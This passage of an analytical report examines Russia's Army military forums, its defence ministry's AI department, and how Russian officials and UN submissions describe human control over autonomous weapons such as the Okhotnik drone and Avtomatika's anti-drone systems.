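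The department invited federal agencies, state corporations, the ARF, the Academy of Sciences, universities and military research organisations. Experts from leading scientific institutions would then discuss and assess the projects, and decide whether the best results should go into a register. The notice calls these results "scientific and technical groundwork", meaning research finished enough for others to build on. Inclusion was a recommendation to use the work in military or dual-use AI and did not guarantee a contract. The department hoped that closer contact between the state customer and developers would shorten the time from research to use.

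The register resembles the database Goncharov had described two years earlier, except that it would contain only projects experts had approved, so officers would not have to work out for themselves which ones were good. But panels and posters are a poor way to find out whether an AI system works. A network that performs well on its developers' own images may fail in fog or against camouflage, and experts would need to test it on data the developers had never seen. The notice doesn't mention such tests. They could have come later at Era, whose discussion club planned a session at the same forum on "digital testing" and digital twins (computer models that stand in for real equipment).

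Hohlov took part from 15 to 17 August, which confirms that the review went ahead. The ARF was invited, but the invitation does not show that it attended. The number of projects the experts saw and the number they put in the register are not public.

Later evidence supports the idea of looking outside the arms industry. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* finds that Russia has been most successful with AI in companies that sell to both civilian and military customers. These companies have larger and more varied data and can keep retraining their models on experience from both markets, which is hard for a developer inside a closed military programme.

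### What the war in Ukraine changed

The exhibition at Army-2022 was more cautious than in earlier years. Bendett and Edmonds report that several Russian military analysts noticed fewer cutting-edge systems and more modernised versions of weapons then in demand. The ministry signed contracts worth over 520 billion roubles (more than $8 billion) for equipment of all kinds, including more Orlan-10, Orlan-30, Eleron-3 and Orion drones, all of which Russian forces were already using in Ukraine. The contracts show that it was spending mostly on things other than AI while speakers at the congress discussed strategic leadership. This doesn't mean the ministry had lost interest in AI, because an army at war has good reason to buy more of the drones its soldiers know before it pays for experimental robots.

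Exhibitors were also responding to particular shortages. Russian troops relied on small Chinese DJI Mavic quadcopters, and two new Russian drones, one from Zala and one called Oduvanchik, were supposedly designed to replace them. This import substitution was much more ordinary than what the congress was proposing, and probably more urgent.

The robotic supply vehicles fit the same pattern. The truck maker Ural showed a robotic version of its standard truck with visual recognition software, intended for remote control or for driving by itself in dangerous areas. Platforma-Mule, also on display, was an unmanned ground vehicle for logistics. Supply trucks are obvious targets, and an unmanned one can carry ammunition forward without risking a driver. The software is also easier to develop than a combat robot's, since it has to find a route and avoid obstacles but does not have to recognise an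 enemy. However, a damaged road or a jammed radio link could stop the vehicle, and Bendett and Edmonds cite no trials of either model. Armed robots were still on show, including a version of the BMP-3 infantry fighting vehicle that could operate without a crew and a combat robot called Bogomol ("praying mantis").

The war also gave the AI department information from combat. Asked whether Russia was using its troops' experience for AI, Yelistratov told TASS that the troops were providing "all the necessary information as a feedback" for making weapons more efficient and smarter (*Russia uses Ukraine combat experience to improve weapon systems*, 2022). He did not say whether this feedback included the images and sensor recordings that developers need to train a neural network, or only soldiers' reports about what had gone wrong.

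### After 2022

AI was again a dominant subject at Army-2023, according to remarks by Osadchuk that TUSUR reported. Yelistratov still headed the AI department at Army-2024, as www1.ru's *Ministry of Defense* (2024) shows. He claimed at the forum that Russia was ahead of its "foreign partners" in AI, which an expert disputed to Fox News. That forum lasted only three days and was the last so far. The Moscow Times (2026) reported that the ministry cancelled the 2025 forum and planned none for 2026, and that the government removed Army-2027 from its list of exhibitions in November 2026. The department's fate is less clear. In July 2026 Deputy Defence Minister Dmitry Shcherbinin described a new structure in which deputy heads in the central military bodies are responsible for digital transformation, but Rossiyskaya Gazeta's report (2026) does not mention the AI department. In November he said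 that some AI systems for battlefield decisions were undergoing combat trials, according to RIA Novosti (2026).

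## What speakers said about human control

Tsalikov made the plainest statement about people and machines at any of the forums when he said at the 2020 round table that AI should extend human abilities. In the Russian text in Krasnaya Zvezda, he said that the purpose of introducing AI was "in no case" to replace people. CNA reports this as a forecast that AI "will not replace people". The original states a purpose, which is weaker than a forecast because a ministry can change it.

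All of Tsalikov's examples concerned information and command. In the newspaper's account, he did not talk about firing weapons or say whether a person had to approve an attack. An officer who gets a faster picture of the battlefield from AI might use it to order an artillery strike or to send out a drone that picks its own targets, and Tsalikov's principle does not clearly rule out using such a drone.

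Deputy Prime Minister Yuri Borisov, who was responsible for the defence and space industries, made a similar remark the same week in an interview with the Russian broadcaster Vesti, outside the forum's sessions. He said the role of the human factor "will only continue to grow", because people create and use every new technology, including robots and AI, and none of it works without them. But he was answering a question about automation in defence production, and he went on to talk about attracting talented young people with grants, housing and good salaries. At most, the remark commits the government to hiring engineers. His point that technology depends on people also applies to a fully autonomous weapon, which people still have to design, build and launch.

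"Human control" can mean several different arrangements. With a human in the loop, a weapon cannot fire until a person approves. In a looser arrangement, the weapon acts by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. In a still looser one, an officer chooses the mission and the weapon does the rest. Whether soldiers must be on the battlefield is a separate question, since a remote-controlled robot takes the soldier out of danger but leaves every decision with a person. Several of the remarks that seem to contradict Tsalikov are about the danger to soldiers rather than who makes the decisions.

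### Robots in the soldier's place

Speaking outside the sessions in 2020, Shoigu said that robots now did a soldier's work and were less vulnerable than a soldier. He also mentioned neural networks, which suggests more than remote control, but a neural network can keep a vehicle on a track or recognise an obstacle without being used in the decision to fire.

Lieutenant General Stavitsky of the engineering troops described such machines in a statement the ministry published in March 2020, ahead of the forum. One was a heavy mine-clearing robot, and another was meant to help engineers working under enemy fire in towns and industrial areas. An army would want both even if a person steered them the whole time.

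In an interview on the sidelines of Army-2022, Yelistratov, who ran the defense ministry's AI department, said it was obvious that future war would be a "war of machines". TASS's *Russian defense ministry introducing AI technologies in army* (2022) reports his reasons, which were that smarter weapons mean fewer losses and that human life is the most valuable thing. But he called such a war "a matter of the future" and said that training still mattered in the present "transition period", a phrase that implies he saw the soldier's current role as temporary. He did not say who would approve attacks in a war of machines.

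A report on the Okhotnik described less human control than any of these remarks. Okhotnik ("hunter") is a large combat drone that operators can control from the ground or from another aircraft, such as the Su-57 fighter. According to CNA, TASS reported during Army-2020 that the ministry would use AI to let the drone "independently search for certain types of targets, report on them and attack", and to do so "fully autonomously". The ministry expected the drone to start entering service in 2024 and was reportedly also preparing it to intercept enemy aircraft before they reached Russian airspace.

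This was a news agency's report from the forum about a planned capability. CNA names no official behind it and found no sign that the ministry had shown the aircraft there. The wording doesn't make clear whether the drone would report a target and wait for an answer, which would keep a person in the loop, or attack without waiting, so that the operator was only informed. "Fully autonomously" favours the second interpretation, though "certain types of targets" means that someone would have decided in advance what the drone could attack.

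### Avtomatika's anti-drone systems

The best description of how people and software might share an attack comes from an exhibitor. Avtomatika, a Rostec company, showed portable systems for stopping drones at Army-2020, including one called Bastion-Avtomatika, and won the exhibition's prize for the best information technology project. By CNA's account, an engagement goes roughly like this:

1. The system identifies an aerial target by itself, even if the target is disguised as something harmless.
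2. It presents its finding and recommends what to do.
3. A person confirms the finding and approves the engagement.

The first two steps are automatic to a degree that varies by system. On the third, CNA writes only that all the systems "appear" to keep a human in the decision chain.

If that is right, the system has a human in the loop in the ordinary sense, because it does not engage until the operator agrees. Whether the operator can catch a mistake depends on what they can see and how long they have to look. An operator with a camera image and a minute to look can check whether the object is really a hostile drone. If twenty drones arrive together and the screen shows only the software's labels, the operator will probably approve all of them. Russian forces had faced repeated drone attacks in Syria, and CNA links their interest in more automation to the threat of several drones or a swarm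 arriving at once. The systems would therefore matter most in attacks that leave the operator little time to check each target.

Avtomatika also showed Kupol ("dome"), which creates an electromagnetic field that the company said no drone could get through. A drone that meets the field loses control and lands. The latest version was more automated and minimised the operator's role, which the company presented as an improvement, as Rostec did with the Roselectronics system. The army might lose one of its own drones through a mistake with Kupol. But Avtomatika said its systems could also work with other air defence weapons, including the Pantsir, a vehicle armed with guns and missiles. If a Pantsir fired at a wrongly identified target, it could bring down an aircraft with people on board. CNA does not report whether the Pantsir's crew would have to approve the shot separately.

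### Settled policy or a stage

There is good evidence that human control was the Russian military's policy at the time. CNA found that keeping a human in the loop was the ministry's standard approach to discussing and developing unmanned systems in 2020. In 2023, Bendett also called it the guiding approach to research and development, and reported that ministry officials said the final decision always belonged to the human commander. The officials' statement is more definite than anything Tsalikov or Borisov said, although Bendett does not name them. Bendett also describes the military's view that AI should not replace people, but his wording is so close to Tsalikov's that he is probably repeating the 2020 statement, so it should not count as separate evidence.

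Some people in the ministry also gave a reason for keeping human commanders that would hold even if the technology matured. As Bendett summarises it, a neural network learns from a sample limited by what experts know and what official manuals contain. It will therefore choose solutions within that sample and miss the resourceful or risky ones that a good commander finds under stress. A human commander draws on a lifetime of experience, which in this view "does not fit into any computer program in principle".

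The argument is weaker than it sounds because it applies only to systems that learn by copying people. A program that learns by fighting many simulated battles can find moves that are in no manual. The argument is also only about planning and command. Recognising a tank and firing at it takes little originality, so someone could accept the argument completely and still build a drone that attacks tanks without human approval.

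Other evidence suggests that statements about human control described only the state of the technology at the time. CNA reported in 2020 that the ministry was still debating fully autonomous operations by military robots, and that its research institutions were discussing an "ever-lessening role" for human operators in future combat. The same year, the ARF's deputy director predicted that robots would eventually replace human fighters because they could act faster, more accurately and more selectively. Bendett describes the statement as often quoted but does not name the speaker, who may not have been Maksim Vakshtein, the ARF official at the round table. The deputy director made the prediction outside the forum, and the ARF funds experiments but does not decide how the armed forces fight. Still, "more selectively" refers to choosing targets, so the prediction was about more than keeping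 soldiers out of danger.

Bendett found similar expectations in Russian military writing. As weapons and tactics became more "intellectual", people would mostly monitor the battlefield, analyse decisions that robots had made, and supervise the issuing of attack commands. Some Russian experts thought the military intended to move completely from human to machine decisions. Four years after the 2020 round table, officials presented a ten-year defence plan with a section on AI. Defense News' *Russian defense plan kicks off separate AI development push* (2024) interpreted this as a sign that Russia was focusing on fielding autonomous weapons.

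These two sets of evidence mostly concern different periods, so both can be right. The ministry could require a person's approval in 2020 and expect to drop that requirement later. No forum speaker said approval would always be necessary, and the ministry probably would not have been debating full autonomy if it had already ruled it out.

A formal rule would be better evidence than any of these remarks, and the ministry seems to have one. Bendett reported that the only official public ministry document alluding to the use of AI across the military came out in March 2023, and that it "enshrines human control over many aspects" of military AI. In a 2025 submission to the UN, Russia said it had adopted a "Concept" in 2022 for the armed forces' work on developing and using weapons with AI. These are probably the same document, adopted in 2022 and released in 2023, but neither source links them.

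Neither of them quotes the rules. In *No New Rules Needed* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, a law institute at the US military academy West Point, the analyst Gerald Mako describes the Concept as internal guidelines for human accountability. Accountability is different from approval, because an officer can be accountable for an attack that a machine chose. The "many aspects" of military AI also may not include the decision to fire.

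### Russia's position in the UN talks

Russia has explained what it means by human control in much more detail in UN talks than any speaker is known to have done at the forum. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Russia's papers for the talks are a better guide to which obligations it would accept than to how its weapons work.

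During the forum years, Russia tried to limit the scope of talks between governments on autonomous weapons. The Russian Federation (2018) argued that governments could at that stage discuss only what future autonomous weapons with "advanced" AI might be, and that they should distinguish these from the highly automated systems already in use. A month after Army-2021, the Russian Federation (2021) opposed both a legally binding agreement and a moratorium on developing and using such weapons.

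In its 2024 submission, Russia defined a lethal autonomous weapon as a fully autonomous unmanned system, "other than ordnance", that carries out combat and support missions "without any involvement of the operator". This definition excludes a drone whose operator approves each attack, and perhaps also one whose operator does very little. The exception for ordnance may also exclude loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target and then crash into it.

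Russia called human control an important constraint on these weapons. It wanted the control system to allow a human operator "or the upper-level control system" to intervene, and if necessary to switch the weapon off. As worded, the higher system could itself be automatic. Russia also insisted that each state should choose its own form of control, which could be something "other than direct control". Its list of methods includes these:

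- making the system more reliable
- limiting the types of target
- limiting how long, where and on what scale the system operates
- intervening or deactivating it in time
- testing it in real conditions
- allowing only trained people to operate it

Responsibility lies with the official who assigns the mission and orders the weapon's use.

Some of these limits could protect civilians. A weapon restricted to attacking warships in a small area of open sea for one hour threatens civilians much less than one searching a city. Russia also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce mistakes caused by an operator's mental or physical state. But these rules do not require anyone to approve a particular attack. The Okhotnik drone, as TASS described it, could comply as long as someone could call it off. An officer would choose the mission and the types of target, and the drone would find and attack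 them. Russia could still describe this as human control, so it could keep that policy permanently even if it later removed the human from the loop.

Russia rejects other states' attempts to set a stricter standard. It considers terms such as "meaningful human control" inappropriate because they have no general relation to law and politicise the talks. Russia is right that the phrase is vague, but its own standard is vaguer because each state would decide for itself what met it.

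In June the Russian Federation (2026) restated this position for military AI in general. It added that AI systems could reduce the risk to soldiers by replacing people in operations in remote or dangerous areas, as Shoigu had said in 2020. It argued that Western ideas of "responsible" military AI would impose rules that suited only the countries promoting those ideas, much as Khramov had said at Army-2021. It also objected to bringing "reliability, explainability and traceability" into the discussion on the grounds that such categories were subjective, although the same paper lists greater reliability as a way of maintaining human control.

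The war in Ukraine shows that even direct human control does not guarantee lawful use. Mako describes small Russian attack drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, so the operator can see and steer throughout the flight despite jamming. Russian forces have used them to hunt civilians. By Mako's figures, short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, 120 per cent more casualties than the year before. Mako also writes that Russian drones use machine vision to navigate and recognise targets, but that a human commander still makes the final decision to attack. If so, practice in the war was still close to what CNA had described in 2020.

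The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide their next steps. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. As the talks ran past their deadline, The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) listed Russia among the countries that were stalling. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the members eventually agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules.

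Løvold reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the account is partly second-hand because this part of the talks was closed. According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the conference president, Julien Thoni, confirmed that "some countries" had objected to "negotiate" but did not name them. The United States also resisted because it wanted more freedom to act.

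Russia had used procedure to limit the talks before. *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (Moyes, 2023) describes how the expert group, at Russia's insistence, excluded observer states, international organisations and campaigners from its final day in May 2023. The group's main conclusion that year was that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, a use those laws already forbid. Any text from the new talks will also need Russia's consent.
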